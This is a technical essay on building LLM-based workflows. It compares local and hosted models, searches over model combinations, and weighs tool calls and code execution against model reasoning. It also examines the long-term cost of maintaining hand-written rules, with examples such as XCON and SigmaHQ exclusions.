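| Call | Gemma4 26B (local) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the request | 91.7% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Choose the type of home action | 96.4% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
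| Issue commands to devices | 94.8% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| Plan an automation | 88.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| Write code for it | 80.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

The gap between the local model and the hosted ones was statistically significant only for writing code, but that doesn't mean the models are equal on the other calls. For device commands, for example, Sonnet 5 was right in all five cases where it and the local model differed.

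The researchers then tested three arrangements on the live system and had a person judge the results. With hosted models for every call, 39 of 43 requests succeeded, at a cost of $2.47. With hosted models only for planning and writing code, 39 also succeeded, at a cost of $0.70. With everything run locally, 35 succeeded. The counts exclude three requests that ran into faults elsewhere in the system, and the costs exclude the local machine and its electricity. All the requests came from one building.

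Smaller models were less predictable. Gemma4 E2B issued commands for 87% of the requests for absent devices. Qwen3.5 0.8B never did, but only because it returned an empty list for all 116 requests in that part of the test, including the ones it should have acted on. A test set for a narrow call therefore needs both cases that call for action and cases that call for none. Developers also can't assume that a bigger model is safer, since the Qwen model with four billion parameters did worse on device commands than the one with two billion.

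The model in the successful arrangement, Gemma4 26B, is also only arguably small. It has well over ten billion parameters, although it uses only about four billion of them for each token. The best model under ten billion got 82% of the device commands right.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar boundary when they compared 16 openly available models with GPT-5 on 30 tasks. Gemma4 26B passed 60.0% of its runs and GPT-5 passed 59.6%. On tasks that needed a single tool call, Gemma passed 100% and GPT-5 98%. On long plans with constraints to track throughout, Gemma passed none and GPT-5 passed 10%, which was better but still not usable. *AgenticQwen* (2026), which describes small models trained specifically to use tools, also reports trouble with open-ended work and very long contexts. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that favours small models by default, recommends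 large ones for long contexts and for judgements that affect safety.

### Searching for the best combination

When each step has several possible methods and models, a developer can't try every combination by hand. Kumar and colleagues automated the search with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm. It represents each combination as a string of genes, with one gene for each step's method and another for its model. The search starts with 12 combinations and runs each on 50 validation cases, separate from the final test. It then mixes and alters the better ones for several generations. The search produces a set of combinations that no other combination beats on both cost and accuracy.

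Many combinations share steps, so the program stores each model reply and reuses it when the same call recurs. For the basketball task, this cut the search cost from about $95 to $12.

The search's clearest saving was on the object-tracking task. One workflow scored 86% on the validation cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 84% with gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model that cost about one seventh as much. On 50 test cases, both scored 78%. With so few cases, the more expensive model could still be several points better, but a developer would need a good reason to pay seven times as much. The workflow used one model for every step, so the saving didn't depend on matching a different model to each step.

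Other gains vanished on the test cases. These are the results for the combinations that had scored highest in validation:

| Task | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate medical scores | 78.0% | 41.7% |
| Check basketball teams' plans | 90.5% | 69.6% |
| Assign people to teams | 80.0% | 62.0% |

Some drop from validation to test is normal. When a search picks the best of about 40 combinations on 50 cases, the winner's score is usually partly luck, and luck alone can add ten points. The drop on medical scores is too large for luck alone to explain, so the validation cases were probably easier than the test cases or of a different mix. For assigning people to teams, a cheaper combination that scored 76% in validation got 70% on the test, eight points above the winner's test score.

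On the murder mysteries, the best combination the search found did not split the task at all. It was a single default call to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got 80% of 50 test cases right. The hand-built workflow had scored 68% with DeepSeek-V3.1, on a larger test set. When one model struggles with a task, it is therefore worth trying another model on the whole task before splitting it.

A workflow with five steps, each with five possible models and four limits on how long the model may reason, has 3.2 million possible combinations. *FlowCompile* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) avoids running them all by testing each step separately, which takes 100 measurements in this example. The researchers record a strong model's inputs and outputs at every step and keep the calls that a model judge rates as sound. They then measure how often each combination of model and limit gives the same result, and how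 long it takes. For steps in sequence, they multiply the accuracies and add the times to estimate how the whole workflow will perform. They report workflows up to 6.4 times faster with strong accuracy.

Wan and colleagues got badly wrong predictions for long chains of calls when they multiplied accuracies. Li and colleagues only need the calculation to rank combinations, and the ranking can still be right even if the estimate for every combination is too low. Finding out whether the best combination is good enough to use still requires testing the whole workflow on new cases.

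## When should a step go to a tool, and who decides when it is called?

A step needs a tool when it lacks necessary information that changing the prompt or model won't supply. The expense program needs the exchange rate for the day of the dinner, which can't be in the training data of a model trained months earlier. A better prompt might get the model to report that the rate is missing, but it can't provide the rate. New code can provide it only by fetching it from somewhere, which is a tool call.

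A step usually needs a tool for one of these reasons:

- The answer depends on current or private data, such as an exchange rate or an employee's earlier claims.
- An exact method already exists, such as a calculator, a database query or a solver.
- The step has to change something outside the program, such as paying the claim. A model that writes "payment sent" has moved no money.

When data is missing, an obvious failure is better than a plausible invention. The failure was obvious in Kumar and colleagues' comparison, where model calls without tools scored zero on the task that needed medical records. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that gathers evidence about why a server ran out of memory, then asks a model for the cause. When the researchers removed a check on the evidence, the model received an empty result and invented a memory leak.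 Code should therefore confirm that a tool has returned data before a model interprets it.

When an exact method exists for a step, a developer could write new code for it, but an existing tool has usually had years of testing. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models* (2026) describes a system called LLM+P that uses an existing planner as its tool. A developer lists the possible actions and what each one requires and changes. The model translates the user's description of the starting point and goal into the planner's formal language, and the planner finds the steps. If the model mistranslates the goal, the planner will produce a correct plan for the wrong goal.

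### Choosing a tool and choosing when to call it

When a step goes to a tool, either code or the model can decide when to call it. In the expense workflow, code calls the exchange-rate service for every claim in a foreign currency and fills in the date and currency from the receipt. In an agent loop, the model would have to detect that francs need converting, pick the right service, write the request and use the rate that came back, and it could go wrong at any of these points. When code makes the call, the main remaining risk is a bad input, such as a misread date.

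A fixed call works only if the developer knows in advance when the program will need it. To check a claimant's note that says "dinner after the Basel fair", the program might need to consult the company calendar, look at the fair's website or message the claimant's manager, depending on what each lookup turns up. Developers would find it hard to write out every sequence beforehand, which is a reason to let a model choose the next call.

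The model and code can also share the decision. The model can return one of a few labels, and code can make the call that goes with that label. Or the model can propose any call, and code can block the ones that break a rule.

### Blueprint First: a written procedure with model calls inside

Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba have a developer write the whole procedure as a script, which they call a blueprint. An engine runs the script and calls a model only at marked points, for tasks such as interpreting an error log.

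Qiu and colleagues tested this on τ-bench in the first version of their paper, from August 2025. In τ-bench, simulated customers ask an airline or a shop for refunds and exchanges, and the agent has to follow company policy. The baseline was ordinary function calling, in which the model picks each tool and its arguments. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both systems, the blueprint scored 77.0% against the baseline's 69.2% on the shop tasks, and 56.0% against 46.0% on the airline tasks. The paper reports an average of 67.7% for the blueprint, a gain of 10.1 points, but the mean of 77.0% and 56.0% is 66.5%, which makes the gain 8.9 points.

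It is harder to tell what produced the gain. They credit the largest part, 11.7 points, to a "double check", in which code intercepts the action the model proposes, compares it with the rules and asks the model to reconsider. They say every row of this analysis used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the row with no components has exactly the scores that the main results give for GPT-4o, and the next row has exactly those of the older Claude 3 Sonnet. The 11.7 points therefore probably include a change of model. Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own function-calling score, the script and double check together added between 3 and 8 points. (The paper lists two different scores for that combination.)

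They also merged tools. Instead of making separate calls to check stock, look up a price and apply a discount, the model made one call, and code inside the tool ran those steps in order. This cut tool calls from 11 to 2 on one shop task and from 9 to 7 on one airline task. They don't report the average reduction across all tasks.

A later version of the paper uses different benchmarks. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning itineraries under a set of constraints, the blueprint passed 35.56% of tasks, while ATLAS, a system of cooperating agents using the same model, passed 18.00%. Constraint violations fell from 275 to 11. Since nearly two-thirds of the blueprint's plans failed, most of those failures must have had causes other than the violations counted.

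The blueprint solved 17 of 30 simulated science experiments and an agent loop with the same model solved 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both failed on experiments such as growing plants, where the procedure has to be discovered during the task. On household tasks with a few standard patterns, the blueprint completed 130 of 134 with one attempt per task, while the best agent loops completed 128 with up to three.

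The clearest case for a fixed rule comes from production. To diagnose a server that has run out of memory, an engineer copies the contents of its memory to a file, which freezes the program until the copy finishes. About six times a quarter, this happened to a server that was still handling customer traffic. Qiu and colleagues added a condition in code that blocks the copy until the server is out of service, and the number fell to zero. They had no control group, but their explanation is easy to believe because a blocked call can't freeze a server. A second program, which sorts crash reports from an Android app, cut false alarms from about 30% to 8%. Qiu and colleagues credit checks that stop the program when it can't find the responsible code, though other changes could have contributed.

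### LLM-as-Code: the program keeps the loop

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that a model should never control a loop whose structure is already known. For example, if a model controls a job that fetches and summarises eight web pages, it might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early, whereas a three-line loop in code visits every page once.

They correctly add that a better model makes such slips rarer without ruling them out. But the loop guarantees only that the model is called eight times, and some of the summaries may still be bad. If a model skips a page once in 10,000 runs, bad summaries are probably a bigger problem than skipped pages. The stronger practical argument for the loop is that it takes almost no effort to write.

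In their framework, each model call is a function stub much like those of Kumar and colleagues. Functions can call other functions, and the program can branch on a model's answer, so the sequence of calls may grow during the run. Each call's prompt contains the chain of calls that led to it and a short summary of each related call that has finished. The prompt's length therefore depends on how deeply the calls are nested, whereas an agent loop's prompt grows with every step. However, a summary may leave out a detail that a later call needs.

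The framework's one measured result covers three of the domains in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer.

| OSWorld domain | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the program (up to 15 steps) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the leaderboard (up to 100 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 93.5% | 78.5% |
| Tasks across several apps | 80.0% | 60.2% |
| Operating system | 100.0% | 91.7% |

Qi and colleagues report overall scores of 86.8% for their agent and 80.4% for its best rival, Holo3. These can't both be averages over the same tasks, because any weighting of the three domains that gives their agent 86.8% would give Holo3 at most about 74%. Holo3's score probably covers more of the benchmark. If so, their agent's lead on these domains is larger than they claim.

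The result is still weak evidence on whether the program or the model should control the loop. The paper takes every baseline from a public leaderboard and doesn't test its own agent with the model controlling the loop, so the gain could come from better prompts, better handling of screenshots or tuning for these domains. A "step" may also cover more work in its program than in the baselines. The paper reports no costs or token counts, although shorter prompts are one of its main claims. It also mentions a second agent, which does research overnight, but gives no results for it.

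Neither project, then, isolates the effect of fixing calls in code. Both groups accept that exploratory work may suit a model-led loop better.

### Code written for each input

Some steps need an exact calculation, but a different one each time. An accountant might ask how much the Zurich office spent on dinners over the cap last quarter, then ask which teams claim most often on Fridays. No single function covers every such question. A model can instead write a short program for each one:

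1. The model receives the question and a description of the available data.
2. It writes a program for that question only.
3. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment with limits on time and access, runs the program.
4. The result goes back to the model or to the next step of the workflow.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a division of labour in which the model proposes a procedure and outside software executes it. This gives exact arithmetic without requiring a general rule, but nobody reviews the program before it runs.

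*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the benefit of code comes from writing it or from running it. Six models were given 1,113 problems in arithmetic, sorting, graphs and similar areas. They got 17.2% right when they reasoned in ordinary language, and 17.4% when they wrote a program and then worked out its result by generating text. When Python ran the same programs, 48.8% of the answers were right.

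So nearly all the gain came from running the code. When the program was correct, the models misjudged its output about two times in three. They reached the right answer despite a failed program in only 1.6% of all attempts. Even with Python, more than half the answers were wrong, because the programs were wrong or didn't run. The models were mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Tong and colleagues say the pattern generally held in a smaller test of frontier models.

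### When code helped, and how well models chose

In that experiment the researchers decided when to use code. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the model decides. In tests of six models on 14 tasks that code can solve in principle, no prompting method was always best.

OpenAI's Code Interpreter lets a model decide when to run Python. With it, GPT-4o multiplied small numbers correctly in text and large ones correctly in code. It made its mistakes on medium-sized numbers, which it still multiplied in text even though they were too long for it to do so reliably. GPT-4o mini and the older GPT-3.5 got every multiplication right because they used code for anything even slightly complicated.

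A follow-up by some of the same researchers, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *CodeSteer*, extended the test to 37 tasks. These are GPT-4o's success rates on five of them:

| Task | Always text | Always code | GPT-4o decides (Code Interpreter) | A small trained model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply numbers | 8% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Solve a sudoku | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out dates | 88% | 72% | 76% | 86% |
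| Plan how to stack blocks | 52% | 32% | 42% | 44% |
| Make 24 from given numbers | 23% | 11% | 18% | 43% |

Code helped most on tasks that need a long calculation but only a short program. It made results worse on date tasks, where Chen and colleagues think writing code restricts the model's reasoning, and on planning tasks, where a correct program has to handle constraints, search and simulation together. In one planning case, the generated program never stopped running.

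The last row has a different explanation. A good program for that puzzle tries every arrangement of the numbers, but GPT-4o often wrote one that only had Python check a single guess, which was no better than a guess made in text. With another prompt, from the agent framework AutoGen, GPT-4o solved 88% of the same puzzles. Telling the model to use code is therefore not enough, and a developer has to read a few of the programs to see whether they calculate the answer.

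Asking a model how confident it is in each approach didn't work reliably either. Averaged over the six models in the 2024 study, this scored 69.4, lower than always using text (73.9) or always using code (77.2), although it helped GPT-4o. These scores, like the averages below, measure each method against the best one on each task. Answering both ways and having the model combine the answers scored highest, at 79.5, but takes at least three model calls.

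*CodeSteer* trains an eight-billion-parameter model to guide GPT-4o over several rounds. The smaller model recommends text or code, evaluates the answer, and either accepts it or prompts another attempt. Two checks inform that decision. A script checks the program for loops and search operations, to catch code that only outputs a guess, and GPT-4o writes and runs further code to test its own answer. With this guidance, GPT-4o's average score rose from 53.3 to 86.4. A small model that chose once between text and code reached 77.9, so most of the gain came from a better first choice.

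Chen and colleagues trained the guide on 28 of the 37 tasks. On the nine it hadn't seen, it still raised GPT-4o's average from 34.5 to 81.3. GPT-4o is long out of date, and newer models may well choose better. The 2026 experiment by Tong and colleagues doesn't show whether they do, because its models had no choice to make. If a developer knows that a step is a calculation, the workflow can require the model to write and run code every time.

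### Errors that come with tools

A tool can return a correct answer to the wrong request. If a receipt is dated 03/06, a model might request the exchange rate for 6 March when the dinner was on 3 June. The service would return the correct rate for 6 March and no error. Checking the arguments against the claim, such as by comparing the date with the trip's dates, would be more likely to catch this than checking the result.

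Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, found that agents requested a reasonable number of records but ran out of tokens because a few were enormous. The agents also answered questions about trends by fetching raw samples and guessing. A database query that returned daily totals would leave the model much less to misread.

More tools also mean more chances to pick the wrong one. GitHub reports that its Copilot coding assistant did 2 to 5 percentage points worse on benchmarks when the model could see all of its roughly 40 built-in tools. It ignored explicit instructions, used tools incorrectly and made unnecessary calls. GitHub cut the visible set to 13 and put the rest into four groups that the model can open when needed. After the change, users also got complete replies 400 milliseconds sooner on average.

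Users can connect hundreds of further tools, and GitHub chooses which to show the model by comparing embeddings of the request with embeddings of the tools. With this method, the right tool was already visible 94.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% when a model made the selection and 69.0% with a fixed list. These figures don't measure whether the model then used the tool properly.

### Vercel's data agent

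Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, from December 2025, is the best-known account of removing specialised tools. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and AI applications, has an internal agent called d0 that turns employees' questions into database queries. The old version had 17 tools for tasks such as searching the data catalogue, finding how tables connect and checking a query's syntax. Vercel had added many of them because it expected the model to have trouble finding data in the catalogue or to invent table names.

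The new version has two tools. One runs commands in a sandbox that contains the catalogue as ordinary files, so the model can search and read them directly. The other runs the database query. The post describes a single tool, but its code lists both. In the printed code, the old and new versions both use Claude Opus 4.5.

On five test questions, the old version answered four correctly and the new one all five. The average time fell from 275 seconds to 77, and average token use from about 102,000 to 61,000. These figures come from Vercel, which also sells the sandbox that the new version runs in. A difference of one question is almost no evidence about accuracy, but the evidence on speed is somewhat better. The old version spent 724 seconds on the question it failed, but on the other four it still averaged about 162 seconds, compared with about 61 for the new version.

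Vercel kept the tool that reaches the company's data. Most of the tools it removed helped the model plan, look up documentation or present results, and a capable model could do that work itself by reading the files. Vercel says the change worked only because the files were already well organised, with consistent names and clear definitions. It expects the same design to produce bad queries faster if the data is poorly documented.

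Giving a model general commands also makes access limits more important, because it can attempt things that no specialised tool would have allowed. According to a webinar page from Vercel, d0 can only read from the data warehouse, so a bad query can mislead an employee but can't delete a table. An agent that pays expense claims can't be read-only when it makes a payment, which is a good reason to keep that call behind a narrow tool with its own checks.

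Vercel removed the tools together and changed how the agent reads its documentation at the same time, so its test can't show which tools did harm. Another team could find out by hiding one tool at a time and rerunning the same set of questions, preferably many more than five.

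## What do hand-written rules cost over time, compared with model calls?

A person has to write each rule or tool, or review what a model wrote, then repair it when the inputs change and decide what to do with cases it doesn't fit. A model call takes less work to set up, but every use takes time and money, its answers can vary between runs, and the provider can change the model. Which is cheaper depends mostly on how often the step runs and how often its rules change.

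### Break-even in tokens and in money

XY-Corp, whose system has a model write a workflow's code once, calculates how many uses it takes to recover the cost of writing it:

```
break-even uses = tokens to generate the code / tokens saved per use
                = 9,600 / 552
                ≈ 17
```

The 552 tokens are what a direct model call used for one function-calling task. The finished code uses none.

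This counts tokens, but output tokens cost more than input tokens. XY-Corp assumes that Claude Opus 4.5 costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and by its figures a direct call costs about $0.0215. At those prices, generating the code would cost $0.14 if all 9,600 tokens were input and $0.72 if they were all output, so it would break even on cost after between 7 and 34 uses.

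Neither version includes the cost of anyone's time. If a person spends one hour reviewing the code, at an assumed $100 an hour, it takes another 4,650 uses to recover that cost. The review may take longer than an hour, since XY-Corp's generated programs have about three times the number of decision points it reports for human code.

XY-Corp's price for Opus 4.5 also looks too high. *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) reports that a call to the later Claude Opus 4.6, with 11,628 input tokens and 1,340 output tokens, cost $0.0916 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. That matches a price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a third of what XY-Corp assumes. If Opus 4.5 cost the same, a direct call would cost about $0.0072, and it would take about 14,000 uses to recover the cost of the hour of review.

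A company with 100 expense claims a day would reach 4,650 uses in about a month and a half, and 14,000 in four to five months. At high volume, the cost of labour hardly matters. For a million uses a month, XY-Corp puts the total at $22,000 for direct calls and $555 for compiled code, both including $500 for servers. Even at the lower model price, the difference would pay for about 70 hours of work a month.

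Code also has advantages in speed and consistency, which the formula leaves out. In XY-Corp's test, a typical run of the code took 4.5 milliseconds, compared with two seconds for a direct call. Repeated runs of the code always gave the same result, while the direct call did so 95% of the time. A two-second delay doesn't matter to an employee who waits days for a refund, but it would matter to a customer waiting for a program to run the same step hundreds of times.

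### Paying for repairs

Most rules need repairs sooner or later. Suppose the code costs G to write and review and saves s per use, and each repair costs R and comes after every u uses. Then, on average:

```
break-even uses = G / (s - R / u)
```

If R / u is as large as s, the repairs use up the whole saving and the code never pays for itself. The table shows the saving left between repairs if each repair takes an hour at $100.

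| Uses between repairs | Saving $0.0215 per use | Saving $0.0072 per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −$79 | −$93 |
| 9,000 | +$94 | −$36 |
| 100,000 | +$2,050 | +$617 |

The middle row roughly describes the company with 100 claims a day if its code needed a repair every three months. At XY-Corp's price, the company would recover an initial $100 in a little over three months, but at the lower price it would lose money every quarter.

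If the code leaves a third of the cases to a model, the saving per use falls by a third. Model calls need upkeep too. When a provider replaces a model, somebody should rerun the tests and may have to adjust the prompt. The inputs can also change even if the model doesn't. XY-Corp says that someone has to monitor the values its narrow calls extract, and that it didn't measure how their accuracy changes over long periods.

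R should therefore be the upkeep of the code minus the upkeep of the model call. For a rule that rarely changes, such as the 60-euro cap, R may be zero or negative, and code is then worth having even at a low volume.

### XCON and its 6,200 rules

The best-known evidence about long-lived rules comes from expert systems, programs that apply rules based on specialists' knowledge. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, used one called XCON to check customers' orders. XCON added missing components, rejected incompatible combinations, and decided where each part should go in the cabinet. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had built it under the name R1.

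DEC received XCON in 1980 with about 750 rules. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside the company, gives about 1,000 rules a year or so later and 2,500 by the mid-1980s. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) puts the number at 6,200 and estimates that about half of the rules changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but changing it was getting harder, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it.

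Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the DEC engineers who took over XCON had no expertise in AI, and none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage it. When DEC added a related system for sales staff, the XCON team had no time to maintain it too, so the company had to train more people. It eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

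Changing half of XCON's 6,200 rules each year meant 3,100 changes, or about 12 every working day. If each change took an hour at $100, a high rate for the 1980s, the work would have cost $310,000 a year. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, puts the savings at $25 million a year and says that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy. A University of Auckland course text reports DEC's own claim of about $40 million a year and says the system cost many millions to build and develop. Neither text shows how DEC arrived at its figure. But even if each change took a full day, the labour would have cost about a tenth of the lower savings estimate, so XCON was probably worth its upkeep.

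DEC's alternatives at the time were also worse. Human editors checking the orders had caused a bottleneck, and attempts to automate the job with conventional programs had failed.

### Changes that no design avoids

Much of the work on XCON came from constant changes to DEC's products. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, cite DEC's estimate that 40–50% of its product knowledge changed each year. They worked on PROSE, a similar system at AT&T, and found that some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed almost as fast. PROSE had to be ready whenever a new product went on sale, so they couldn't choose when to update it.

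DEC would have had to do this work even with a language model. The model's training data wouldn't include the dimensions of a cabinet the company designed last month, so somebody would still have to put them in the prompt or a database the model can query.

A better design can reduce the work of each change. PROSE keeps the facts about products in one place, separate from the program that uses them. For example, one type of shelf has seven slots that two kinds of circuit pack share, so a rule in PROSE limits the number of one kind to seven minus the number of the other. Product experts can read such rules with a little help. The software flags many contradictions between rules, and it uses the same facts to design a configuration and to check one that a customer has drawn up. Similarly, the expense program could keep each country's dinner cap in a table, so that a new cap means changing one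 number.

A set of rules can grow without getting more complicated. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) describes rules for detecting faults in building equipment, which ten experts helped to develop. The set grew from 18 rules to 118 over seven years, with 11 major updates. Most of the growth came from covering more equipment. The number of equipment types rose from three to 16, while the average number of rules per type rose only from six to about seven.

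Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide by Martin Zinkevich that predates today's language models, recommends launching a product with a simple heuristic, or rule of thumb. It warns that a complex heuristic becomes unmaintainable and advises moving to a trained model once there is data to train it on. In XCON's case, accuracy alone would have given little warning that the rules were becoming unmaintainable, because the results were still satisfactory. How long a typical change takes and how often a change breaks another rule would be better signs.

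### Exceptions that nobody removes

Rules also become complicated because people keep adding exceptions to them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a shared collection of rules for spotting suspicious activity in computer logs. If a rule raises too many false alarms, a maintainer adds an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular circumstance.

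One rule, for instance, raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of the Defender security software. But Defender upgrades remove and re-add those tasks, so each upgrade set off the alert. A maintainer sensibly fixed this with a few lines that made the rule ignore changes by machine accounts.

Over the nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions remain in force after three years. Exclusions on rules that were the collection's only protection against a type of attack lasted about as long as those on other rules, so maintainers apparently weren't reviewing the riskiest exclusions first. These counts come from a program that compares versions of the rules. In a check against human labels, 83% of the exclusions it found were real, and it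 found 91% of the real ones.

These figures don't show that most of the exclusions should be removed, since an old exclusion may still be correct. But checking whether it is takes much more work than adding it did, because someone has to learn why it is there, whether the reason still holds and whether anything now depends on it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that nobody is responsible for removing exclusions, although someone has the task of adding them when false alarms appear.

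Exceptions are easier to remove if a developer saves the case that prompted each one as a test, with a review date. The same applies to prompts, which can also fill up with exceptions. A prompt instruction to treat Swiss receipts differently may be even harder to remove than a line of code, because nobody can tell by reading it which other receipts it affects. But a model can often handle an unusual case without an exception, which is why Goyal's team chose a prompt over hundreds of entries for classifying support calls.

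### Web scripts that a model writes once

Web pages are hard for fixed code to handle because they can change at any time, and the script's owner usually has no control over the changes. A script finds each button or field on a page by a locator, such as the element's identifier in the page's code. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) cites research in which recorded test scripts broke mostly because locators or page structure changed. The functions were usually still there, so a person could have kept using the page.

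Chundru's system has a model read a page once and write a list of browser actions. A person reviews the list, and an ordinary program then carries it out as often as needed without calling the model. Chundru, who works for a company called Selfotix, compares the system's cost with an agent loop's for collecting five facts from each of 500 profiles. The loop reads a page of 20,000 tokens five times for each profile, for a total of 2,500 calls and an estimated $150. Reusing earlier results could cut this to about $15. Writing the list of actions once costs less than $0.10.

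Much of that gap comes from an expensive baseline. Chundru's system shortens a page by up to 85% by removing scripts, styling and hidden elements before the model reads it, but the loop in the comparison gets the whole page. The loop also makes five calls where one narrower call could extract all five facts. With both improvements, the job could take 500 calls of about 3,000 tokens each. At the $3 per million tokens that Chundru's estimate implies, the input would cost about $4.50.

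The script would still be cheaper to run, but each run would save only about the cost of three minutes of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour. That wouldn't cover the review if the company ran the job once, but running it every day would save about $1,600 a year.

Chundru tested the system on three kinds of task:

| Task | Attempts that gave a usable script | Correct results from those scripts |
|---|---|---|
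| Extract business profiles from listings | 46 of 50 | 98% |
| Fill in forms | 8 of 10 | 95% |
| Identify the technology behind a website | 47 of 50 | 96% |

Together, the two rates mean that about three in four attempts at the forms would work without help. Chundru says a person can usually fix a faulty script in seconds and bring reliability close to 100%, but gives no measurements of the repairs. The test pages were private, so other researchers can't easily repeat the experiment.

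### When the page changes

If a locator no longer matches anything, Chundru's program is designed to stop and request a new locator from the model for that element only, keeping the order of the steps the same. Chundru doesn't test this design on a page that has changed, and lists automatic recompilation as future work.

The paper argues that repairs will be rare, because major redesigns happen roughly once a year and smaller changes seldom affect the parts of a page that the locators rely on. It offers no data for this and acknowledges that longer studies are needed. Whether the rules save money also depends on how often the job runs. For the daily job, a full day of repairs each year would cost half of the $1,600 saved. A monthly job would save about $54 a year, which is less than the cost of one hour of repairs.

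A failure is easy to notice when the script stops. In Microsoft's network platform, for example, a firmware update broke a parser and triggered an automatic demotion. But a page redesign could also leave a locator that still works and now returns a different business's phone number. Chundru's check would miss this error because it tests the form of the extracted data.

Other systems are designed to make repairs smaller or avoid them. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) presents TESSARA, which breaks a testing goal into steps and records which code carries out each one. If a button moves, a developer or a model should have to rewrite only the code for that step. An agent loop can instead look for a button by its meaning, such as the main button in a checkout form. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution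 with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) reports that such a loop recovered from 67% of errors that would have stopped a fixed script. A loop adds the cost of model calls to every run, even when nothing has changed, so calling the model only after a failure should give most of the benefit for much less money.

Repairing scripts doesn't prevent every failure. An agent with a library of scripts may choose one that still works but doesn't suit the current situation. A script can also fail on an unchanged page because of a problem during the run, such as an expired login. *SkillShift-Bench* therefore adapts the part of the system that runs the scripts and leaves the stored scripts unchanged.

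### Should stable work move into code?

XY-Corp and Chundru both expect code to take over stable, repetitive work. XY-Corp says that the price of using models has fallen roughly tenfold a year, but that companies' use has grown even faster, so they spend more in total. It predicts that generating code once and running it many times will become the usual design for well-specified, high-volume workflows. Chundru argues that developers who wait for cheaper models are treating a fault in the design as a pricing problem.

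A company's total spending is the wrong figure for deciding about a single step, though. If the price of a call falls tenfold and the company still handles 100 expense claims a day, the code saves a tenth as much per claim. Recovering the cost of an hour of review would then take 46,500 claims instead of 4,650, or about 15 months. XY-Corp's argument works only for steps whose volume grows as fast as the price falls.

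Model prices can fall quickly when a competitor appears. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* compared OpenAI's o1, at $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, with DeepSeek's R1, which was about 27 times cheaper at $0.55 and $2.19. One comparison between two older models can't confirm that prices fall tenfold every year, but it shows how quickly a break-even calculation can go out of date.

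Better models also reduce the work of writing and repairing code. Larson's team can turn a prompt into a script in one attempt almost every time. Most of the remaining work is human review, which shrinks more slowly as long as somebody has to understand the result.

The case against adding structure draws on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. By the same reasoning, the steps a developer builds around today's model may hinder the next one.

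Some of the evidence on language model programs fits this. Elicit selected paragraphs partly because its 2022 model couldn't take a whole paper as input, and current models can. Vercel's data agent got faster after the company removed most of its tools. On the murder mysteries, a single call to a different model beat Kumar and colleagues' hand-built workflow.

Sutton's essay recommends two general methods, learning and search. A search is a program, so the essay is not an argument against code. The trip-planning code that far outscored a hand-built workflow of model calls was a search, and the workflow looks more like the kind of method Sutton warns about.

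The essay also concerns decades of research, while a business can recover the cost of a simple rule within weeks. If the rule saves money this year, it doesn't matter much that a better model will replace it next year, provided somebody then deletes it. The SigmaHQ figures suggest that old rules often won't be deleted unless that is someone's job. Sutton's warning therefore applies most strongly to structure that many other parts of a program depend on, because it is the hardest to remove.

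### Code that better models still need

Whether a piece of code will outlast the current model depends on why the developer wrote it.

| Purpose of the code | Example | With a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Make up for a weakness in the model | Splitting a paper that is too long for the model to read | Often unnecessary, and sometimes harmful |
| Supply facts | Fetching an exchange rate, or listing the parts in a new product | Still necessary, because the model has no other way to know them |
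| Enforce a limit | Blocking a memory copy on a server that still has customers | Still necessary if a single breach does serious harm |
| Check or undo an action | Looking for a reservation in the airline's database | Necessary for as long as some errors remain |
| Do exact work cheaply | Converting francs to euros | Still faster and cheaper |

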